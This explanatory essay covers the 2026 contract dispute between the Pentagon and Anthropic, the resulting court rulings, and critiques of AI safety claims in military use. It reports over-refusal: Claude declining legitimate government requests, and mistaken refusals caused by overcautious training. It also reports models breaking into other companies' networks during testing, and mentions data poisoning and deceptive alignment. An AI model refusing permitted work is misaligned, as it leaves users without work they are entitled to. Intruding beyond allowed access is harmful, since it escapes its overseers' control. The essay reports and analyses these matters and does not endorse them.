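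The Pentagon wrote in the contracts that it wanted this because the companies had "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a good sense of where the technology was about to go. It said their help would let the department "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks of near-term models. When CDAO announced the awards, it had likewise described frontier AI companies as pioneers in addressing the technology's benefits and risks.

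So the Pentagon did buy knowledge about AI risk from the companies that create that risk. A developer that routinely tests its models for dangerous abilities has useful knowledge to offer, because it sees a new model before its customers do and may already know which attacks or failures have become easier. This supports part of what Anthropic and OpenAI have argued, namely that a company's safety work can be valuable to a national-security customer.

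The forecasting provision gives less support to the claim that safety research makes a particular model fit for sensitive work. It concerns future models and features, but an analyst needs evidence about the model she is using. A company can accurately predict that its next model will be good at hacking and still sell a current model that makes up troop movements. The Pentagon also requested forecasts from all four companies, so it evidently did not reserve this work for those with the strongest reputation for safety.

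The companies making the forecasts also sell the products, so they may exaggerate dangers that make their products look powerful and play down ones that would reduce sales. Heidy Khlaaf, a weapons-safety expert, has called such self-reporting a conflict of interest. Officials could partly guard against this by comparing the four companies' forecasts, since a company has little reason to overlook a danger in a rival's product. But companies with similar interests might all neglect the same problem. The forecasts are not public, so outsiders cannot check how many came true or whether the companies delivered them at all.

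### How the agreements differ

In the passages The Intercept published, Google's agreement is the most detailed about teaching and advice. Google was to help "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, lead the seminars on responsible AI and give officials briefings, some of them classified, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries". Google was therefore expected to supply intelligence about foreign actors as well as receive it. It may know a good deal about how these actors use AI, since they attack or misuse its products.

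It is hard to tell how unusual Google's terms are, because the other companies may have accepted similar ones in passages that the government redacted. Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, the government also redacted the descriptions of deliverables that the Pentagon added to the contracts as the project expanded.

Congress knew little more. In a letter of July 6, 2026, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had described the classified agreements announced that May only as allowing "lawful operational use". She asked Hegseth to provide the full text and explain any differences between the companies' terms. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic, and how it compared the accuracy of different providers' models.

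#### OpenAI's amendment for classified networks

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026 extended the company's work to classified networks after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed.

Under the amendment, OpenAI places its engineers inside the military to help government employees install and use its system. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which direct US operations in each region of the world. OpenAI had publicly presented its cleared engineers as one of its safeguards, but the readable part of the amendment describes their job as making the product work for the customer. An engineer might well notice misuse, but would also be under pressure to keep the customer satisfied.

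The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The section may set out how OpenAI runs its classifiers and checks compliance with its red lines, how the Pentagon supervises the system, or how people review the system's output. The title fits all three, so it isn't evidence for or against OpenAI's claim that it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models.

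The released papers for Google and xAI contain no section on oversight, but they don't establish that OpenAI negotiated safeguards its rivals did not. When The Intercept published its report, the government had not yet released the other companies' agreements for classified networks, so OpenAI's classified amendment is being compared with papers from an earlier or different stage of its rivals' work. Google's and xAI's unreleased agreements may include an oversight section, although what is known of Google's classified deal suggests that OpenAI did get safeguards that Google did not.

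### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The released papers include an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) reported that the updated contract's deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for national-security problems. The contract defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

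The contract papers do not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to eliminate. Khlaaf thought it probably wanted a model with few or no safeguards. It may instead have wanted one that, like Claude Gov, refuses legitimate work less often.

A refusal rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together. Suppose officials send a model 1,000 requests, of which 990 are legitimate and 10 cross one of OpenAI's red lines. A model that refuses exactly those 10 has a refusal rate of 1 percent, and so does a model that answers all 10 but refuses 10 legitimate requests. To reach a rate of zero, a model would have to answer every request, including those OpenAI says it forbids. A better specification would set separate targets for legitimate requests refused and forbidden requests answered.

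OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the released document appears to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed, final version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation and later stopped replying. Some days after the first confirmation, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but did not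 say when.

There are reasons to doubt the denials. The Intercept requested only final contracts, expressly excluding drafts, and none of the papers it received is labeled a draft. A separate page signed by OpenAI and the government shows that they agreed to some expanded version of P00003 on February 6, 2026. If the released text is that version, OpenAI accepted the phrase.

But a clerical error is also plausible. Negotiators often exchange several drafts under one version number, and an official collecting files for a lawsuit could easily have picked the wrong one. The signed page shows only that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003, not necessarily this text. OpenAI's denial is also specific enough that the real contract could disprove it, so a false denial would be risky.

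Only OpenAI has said that it never agreed to the phrase. The Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the wording on February 6 and the two sides had dropped it three weeks later, when they signed the amendment for classified networks.

Judging by both sides' accounts, the Pentagon almost certainly wanted such models. OpenAI itself says the proposal came from the department. It remains unclear whether OpenAI ever signed the clause and how often the models it delivered refuse requests. A company can reject a phrase in a contract and still train a model to refuse less.

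The government does not appear to have published the corrected document as of early December 2026. Even if it does so later, the public may not learn what replaced the phrase. In the February 27 amendment, the government redacted all of the text under the same heading, which is about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models".

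## The Pentagon's view: a dependable model serves every lawful use

The Pentagon's wish for models that rarely refuse fits its leaders' view that a commander can depend on a model only if it will do anything the law allows. In their view, any limit a supplier imposes on lawful use is a defect, whatever the supplier's reasons. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government, described the disagreement at the start of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans. The department said that it should decide this, not a private company.

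### The "any lawful use" term

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this view into a contracting rule in January 2026. His department issued three memoranda on January 9, and he gave a speech three days later. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), described the result as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. The main memorandum, an AI strategy addressed to senior leaders, began with President Trump's policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI (Department of War, 2026).

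In a passage on the meaning of responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California later recorded. Such a term lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the seller's usage policy prohibits. The term covers only permission, so a model sold under it may still misread a report, and the seller does not have to show how often that happens.

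### Why a limit might count as a fault

Neither Hegseth nor Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the case out as a formal argument. Their statements support this version of it:

- Officials acting within the law decide how the military uses its tools. Suppliers do not.
- A supplier's limit can make a model fail during a lawful operation, because the supplier objects to the use or has trained the model to refuse it.
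- A commander who loses a tool at a critical moment suffers the same harm whether the cause was a bug or a principle.
- A limit on lawful use is therefore a form of unreliability.

Amodei had accepted that military decisions belong to the military, so the dispute is about the rest of the argument.

Michael developed this view in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026, which contains the government's entire written rationale for treating Anthropic as a security risk. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also feared "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

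He gave four reasons for distrusting Anthropic. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had, in his account, asked for a role in approving operations, and had argued its case in the press while negotiations continued. One of its executives had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing contract allowed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connect the last complaint with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

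The episode shows how a supplier can cause trouble without switching anything off. An officer planning the next raid may want a backup if she hears that someone at Anthropic was unhappy about the last one, even if her contract plainly covers her use of Claude. But the record does not show what worried the executive. If he doubted that Claude could do the job, his question was the kind of warning a buyer should want. The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025 partly to get such warnings, and it will get fewer if it treats questions as signs of hostility.

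The Pentagon's argument is more convincing when a limit is vague. Suppose an intelligence unit wants Claude to sort a million phone records from a border region to find smugglers, and a tenth of the numbers belong to Americans. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is mass surveillance of Americans. If the law is the only limit, the unit can ask the Pentagon's lawyers and act on their answer. If Anthropic's limit also applies, the unit has to ask the company or guess how it would interpret the limit.

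Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, called this problem "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Some critics of the Pentagon's conduct also took the concern seriously. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, found serious legal problems with the measures against Anthropic but granted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

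### Predictable limits and unpredictable errors

A model that always declines two known uses is predictable, and the Pentagon can plan to use something else for them. The same is true of a bridge that military engineers have rated for the weight it can carry. An officer who knows that the bridge cannot hold tanks sends them another way. She would call the bridge unreliable if it sometimes collapsed under a truck it was rated to hold, but not because it cannot hold tanks.

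This reply works well for clear limits but not for the phone records, because "mass surveillance" has no measurable threshold. It would also fail if the supplier granted exceptions by telephone, as Michael says Anthropic once proposed, because commanders can plan around a refusal only if they know in advance that it will hold. Better definitions, with worked examples, would have met much of the Pentagon's concern. Michael and Amodei had time to write them, since they exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

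An "any lawful use" term is also vague, because lawyers disagree about surveillance law, but it lets the Pentagon settle the disagreement itself. That helps a commander in a hurry, but it does not make the model work any better.

Anthropic could also reply that its limits had not hindered the military. They were in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026. However, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the appeals court, restrictions built into the model itself had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

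The commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are one known example. In Lin's court, the government relied on those refusals and on the executive's question about the military operation. Neither shows that one of the two contractual limits stopped a mission, so the evidence better supports a complaint about overcautious training than one about those limits.

The Pentagon's argument also leaves out most of the ways a model can fail. Suppose officials send a model 10,000 lawful requests. It refuses five because of the supplier's limits and answers about 100 of the others, or 1 percent, wrongly. Removing the limits would reduce the failures only from about 105 to about 100, even if the model handled the five new tasks perfectly. The Pentagon could reply that the refusals might come at the worst possible moments, but so might the errors, which are harder to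 notice than refusals because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

### From the deadline to the removal order

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs, to take Claude without the restrictions.

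A military can need a tool and distrust its maker at the same time, and the need makes the distrust more serious. The two threats alone are therefore weak evidence that Hegseth's fear was not genuine. Lin later treated them as contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

Amodei refused on February 26, citing democratic values and Claude's unreliability. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial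 activity" with Anthropic.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems, and it bars the product from them. Hegseth made the finding on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

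The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin that the designation in her case still let contractors use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. With a general license, contractors could also use it to write software for a Pentagon national-security system, unless the department separately told them not to. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of secret sabotage, because a sabotaged model could plant a flaw in the software it writes.

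Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws exclusively to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude under one law but not the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026)).

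### Why two courts differed

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the difference accounts for much of the disagreement.

| | Section 3252, from a 2010 law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
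| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the older definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. Hegseth's post had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum had cited the company's hostility "through the press" as raising the risk. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. She ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first. Her decision left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

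Lin also considered what officials did afterward. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for defensive cybersecurity. News reports said the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Agencies do not normally seek new software from a company they suspect of sabotage, although a government can test a cybersecurity model more cautiously than it uses a model in a war.

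Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, but the majority disagreed based on the law's wording. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On this reading, a company that shapes its model so that it will not perform a function manipulates the model and denies the function, whatever its motive. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

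The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the two courts did not contradict each other about the statutes, but they disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. The majority also excused the Pentagon for not giving advance notice, because it had needed to move quickly and had heard Anthropic's objections later.

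Part of the explanation is that the judges were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, while the appeals court reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The broader measures are much harder to explain as a response to a contract dispute.

The government had also told Lin that it acted because Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms in February would not have saved the company, and Michael had no reason to be pleased that a deal was close on March 4. His email makes sense if the problem was the term Anthropic refused, as the appeals court found, because signing would have solved it. The appeals court's explanation fits the negotiations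 better, but it leaves less reason to call Anthropic a possible saboteur.

### The power to change the next model

Both courts considered how much control Anthropic has over Claude once the Pentagon is using it. The evidence before Lin was one-sided and showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the finished model after supplying it. The model does not change on its own, and to change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The government eventually stopped defending Michael's claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

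When Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch", the D.C. Circuit majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. The Pentagon, the judges wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good point, because a buyer can refuse an update, but the field changes every few months and the buyer would soon be using an outdated model. A company that controls the next version therefore has real power over its customer.

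But every AI company has that power, as xAI's July 2025 update to Grok showed. Anthropic stood out because it had announced which uses it would restrict. A supplier that made no such announcement could build similar restrictions into its next model, and the Pentagon would have less warning.

Katsas also wrote of a more immediate danger, the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A model can fail this way without a kill switch. For example, a company might train its model not to choose human targets by itself. If an air-defense officer then asked the model during a missile attack to decide which incoming missiles to intercept first, it might mistake her request for a forbidden one and refuse. She could not have learned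 of the problem from the usage policy, because the company never meant to block this use.

Such mistaken refusals are the best support for the claim that limits make a model unreliable. Testers could measure how often they occur by sending the model several thousand lawful requests that resemble forbidden ones and counting the refusals. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before using it, and the administrative record before Lin contained no discussion of why such testing would be inadequate. Tests cannot cover every situation, but a commander would have learned more from a measured refusal rate than from Michael's general warnings.

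A contract could have addressed the fear of tampering, and NSPM-11 later directed agencies to use contracts or other means to do so. The appeals court did not require the Pentagon to try a narrower remedy. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of a "granular inquiry" into every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. It also held that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary. The court therefore did not find that Claude had behaved badly or that excluding it made the military safer.

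Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighboring terms in the law, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. A company that openly enforces its contract does not fit that description. Under the majority's reading, she warned, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a risk. Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

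Her warning matters for safety as well as for contracts. If a supplier discovers that its model often misidentifies ambulances in infrared images, it should restrict the model's use on those images until it has fixed the problem. But if an unwelcome restriction can lead to a designation, the supplier has a reason to deliver the model without restrictions and mention the problem quietly or not at all.

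On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret the threats the law addressed when Congress's own words described those threats differently. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, feared that the law could be used to coerce suppliers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in late November, and the exclusion remained in force.

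### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon recruited other suppliers while the lawsuits continued. On May 1, 2026, it announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including chip and cloud suppliers as well as developers of frontier models. It said all eight agreements were for "lawful operational use".

That phrase may make the agreements sound more uniform than they are. Google agreed to adjust its safeguards on request, while OpenAI says it kept control of its own. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon tolerated a technical limit that OpenAI controlled after rejecting contractual limits that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

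On September 10, Michael estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude. Vincent reported that he also said work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier and the rest would move by the end of September. The 180 days allowed in March had run out at the start of September, so the move was slightly late, but it was still quick for software that the military and its contractors had built into many systems.

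Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He was defending his own decision and gave no test results. Users can judge speed and convenience, but an analyst who prefers one model's summaries may not notice that it leaves out more warnings. Each transferred task needed new testing, because earlier evaluations of Claude could not show how its replacements would behave.

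Michael also argued for the change on grounds unrelated to the dispute over limits. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company supplied it. If that model had been Gemini and Google had fallen behind, the military would have been stuck with second-best technology. He wanted several models available because the industry's leader might change every month.

This is a sound reason to buy from more companies, and it would have been just as sound if Anthropic had accepted every term. Having several suppliers would also protect the Pentagon if one had a technical failure, went bankrupt or changed its policy. But it weakens the case for excluding Claude altogether. If several tested models are ready for use, a commander can give one of them the tasks that another will not do, and a supplier's limits are less likely to endanger an operation. Officials would have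 to assign the tasks beforehand, because switching in the middle of a battle might take too long. Michael was already thinking this way when he said that the models "have different attributes depending on the mission".

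## The critics' view: a seller's safety claims do not prove fitness

The Pentagon complained that its suppliers were too cautious. Critics outside government worry instead that a supplier's reputation for safety will lead officials to trust models that nobody has shown to be fit for war. Safety engineers, human rights advocates and some of the companies' own employees share this worry, but they disagree about the remedy.

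### What "safe" means to an engineer

Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's policy change and the Pentagon's testing, is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. Engineers in her field call a machine safe only for a defined use, after they work out how it could hurt someone in that use and show that the risk stays below an agreed limit.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explain where such limits come from. Risk tolerance is how much harm a society will accept from a technology, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. For protective equipment, engineers use Safety Integrity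 Levels, which grade a system by how often it fails when someone needs it:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 percent |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 percent |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 percent |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 percent |

A model might be used to warn an officer when a proposed target is next to a hospital. If it missed one such case in 50, a 2 percent failure rate, it would reach only level 1. To reach level 3, it could miss no more than one in 1,000. The officer could not learn which level it had reached from research on whether it might someday deceive its developers.

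Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies borrow engineers' terms and change what they mean. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a limit in a particular use. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind instead derived a target from the safety case, which reverses the order. Other proposals include promises that models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but give no number and do not define the term. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, as a proxy for how likely and severe the harm would be.

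Critics argue that safety thresholds are weakened because no public body has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable, which leaves the companies and allied safety groups to decide. These companies and groups invoke a race with China and speculative threats to human survival, which make delay look more dangerous than error. Officials who know the term "safety case" from other defense systems may assume that a model has met the usual standard, and approve it. The critics conclude that the rush to stay ahead of China weakens the United States, because the military comes to rely on systems that fail often and that enemies can attack.

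The weakest step in the critics' argument is the claim that officials were misled. The closest example Khlaaf and West give is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was meant to work out how to evaluate these models and, in their account, looked at general capabilities instead of applying established standards. This shows that the Pentagon used the companies' approach, but not that borrowed vocabulary misled officials. Hegseth's department had its own reasons for moving fast, and it did not need safety researchers to persuade it to halve its operational testing office.

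In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that policymakers had concentrated on whether AI might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected militaries' existing use of AI for surveillance and finding targets. Anthropic's first exceptions for intelligence agencies illustrate this. They covered only models below the company's tier for catastrophic misuse, but a model's tier does not measure how often it would wrongly identify someone as a suspect.

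In the same paper, Khlaaf and colleagues raised a problem with traceability, the practice of documenting everything that goes into a system. Commercial models learn from enormous amounts of web text and from ratings by many workers, and an adversary could use either to plant a hidden flaw. The researchers therefore suggested studying whether the military should build separate models, though they doubted that these would be more accurate.

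The best reply to the engineering criticism comes from other safety engineers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree that AI developers have misunderstood safety cases, but think established methods can fix this. Developers tend to call a model safe because they found nothing dangerous before release, whereas aircraft engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Their paper includes a sketch of a safety case that covers deceptive alignment. On this view, alignment research has a place in engineering because it identifies failures that engineers would not otherwise know to look for.

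Recent events support worries about models acting on their own, which Khlaaf and West treated as speculative in 2025. In 2026, as The Intercept reported, Khlaaf cited disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. She took this as a reason to doubt that the companies should help build guardrails. It is also a reason to study how models behave with little supervision, which alignment researchers were already doing.

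Anthropic's position on weapons is closer to the engineers' idea of safety than its advertising was. Amodei wanted the military to use Claude only for what it could "reliably and responsibly do", according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). This position ties safety to a specific use, as Khlaaf and West demand, but does not set a threshold.

### Companies that help set their own standard

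The July 2025 contracts paid the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that such forecasts had so far contained little evidence and focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

The conflict of interest can do harm even if every forecast is honest. A company that decides which dangers matter also decides which tests it has to pass. If it names biological weapons as the main danger, tests for them and publishes a good result, a buyer may feel reassured about a model that nobody has tested on intercepted phone calls in Arabic. Khlaaf and West report that such models are notably poor at Arabic, and that Israel's military has nevertheless used them to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets.

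Khlaaf and West's deeper objection is political. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For Khlaaf and West, a company that does both takes a decision about acceptable deaths away from the public.

The companies can reply that they know their systems best. They see a model before anyone else does, and an evaluator who refused their help would miss failures they could have pointed out. In aviation, regulators use a manufacturer's knowledge without letting it choose the standard, since the Federal Aviation Administration approves each design against the agency's own airworthiness requirements. Outside audits can be added, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Khlaaf also wants independent assessment, so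 the two sides have similar positions on this.

An auditor can catch a company that misreports its results, but still needs a threshold to audit against. Letting the Pentagon set the threshold would replace the seller's conflict of interest with another, because the department wants the models quickly. Starr himself warned that military organizations tend to put the survival of the institution or regime ahead of preventing harm to individuals. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's AI Act excludes defense entirely, so the Pentagon cannot borrow a civilian standard from it. Congress is the obvious body to set limits in the United States, but it has not seen the full text of the classified agreements.

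### Responsible talk and the choice of targets

Some critics would object to the companies' military work even if the models passed every test. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* traced the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to different ideas of "responsible AI". The organization wants a treaty to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, which it says would struggle to tell civilians from fighters and make it hard to hold anyone accountable for unlawful deaths. Anthropic's red line partly matches this position, but only for now, because Amodei expects that such weapons may become reliable enough.

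Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher who criticized the timing of the red lines, told The Intercept that the contracts showed the companies were far more involved in military AI than people had understood. Her concern suggests how talk of responsibility could make it easier to bring these systems into war. A red line draws public attention to the forbidden use, so permitted uses close to it get less scrutiny. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them and assess whether striking them would be legal. If a person approves each strike, none of these uses crosses Anthropic's line on fully autonomous weapons.

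In *Artificial Reason*, a Boston Review panel discussion from May 2026, Goodfriend contrasted the companies' promises of precision with the errors of systems already in use. She said that anomaly-detection software in Palantir's Maven system makes many mistakes on satellite images of terrain unlike that in its training images. She also stressed the speed of the strikes, saying that Israel struck Gaza once every two minutes at the height of its bombing and that Israel and the United States together struck Iran once every 77 seconds.

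At those rates, a day's strikes would rise from 720 to about 1,120. The wars differ too much to credit AI with the whole increase, but with that many more strikes, the share that are mistaken would have to fall by about 36 percent just to keep the number of mistakes the same. A more reliable model could therefore contribute to more wrongful deaths if commanders strike more often because of it.

Another panelist, the historian Kevin Baker, thought critics should spend less time on accuracy. He said these systems often hit exactly what the military asked them to hit, and that what to target and whether to fight the war at all are political questions. He complained that arguments about Claude's part in a bombing had crowded out arguments about the war. This limits what the engineering critics can achieve, because an army could meet every safety threshold while fighting an unjust war.

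Employees have made a more personal version of the objection. Google staff who asked their chief executive to refuse classified work wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the things he had worked to improve might now harm people. Gemini is too large and slow to run on a drone today, but he feared that a contract allowing every lawful use could become the norm for later models that can.

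### Would a careful supplier do less harm?

The usual reply is that the state will buy AI from someone, so it is better for a careful company to supply it. Google could point out that it was not the only company to accept the Pentagon's terms, as Nolan noted. Scientific American reports that Amodei has said Anthropic will support national defense except in ways that would make the country "more like our autocratic adversaries".

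The first half of the reply is largely true of the United States in 2026. The Pentagon replaced most of Claude's classified work in about six months. But each company that signs because the others will also makes it easier for the next one to sign. The New York Times reported that before Google's deal, some officials were reluctant to rely on the company, partly because its staff had protested in 2018 and had now signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who opposed the deal and later resigned, quotes the report in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). The Pentagon's alternatives depended in part on what the companies and their employees were willing to do.

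Whether a careful supplier does less harm depends on what it can know and stop once the military has the model. Anthropic cannot monitor or change a Claude model after delivering it, OpenAI concedes that it may have limited visibility into highly sensitive work, and Google has no veto. In their letter, Google employees warned that "trust us" would be the only guardrail on classified networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

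Turner used this to argue against Google's rule for accepting work, which requires the benefits to substantially outweigh the risks. Google cannot weigh the risks of a use that nobody will tell it about. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has defended the rule by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic values may not win out. That may justify working with the military, but Google would still lack the information it needs to apply its rule.

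The strikes on Iran show how little a supplier can do at short notice, because one that objected to them could not have withdrawn its model in time. The military allegedly used Claude in the strikes on February 28, two days after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and hours after President Trump told agencies to stop using it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Anthropic AI reportedly used in US-Israel strikes on Iran*. This did not defy Trump's order, because the Pentagon had six months to comply, and the reported uses may not have broken Anthropic's rules either.

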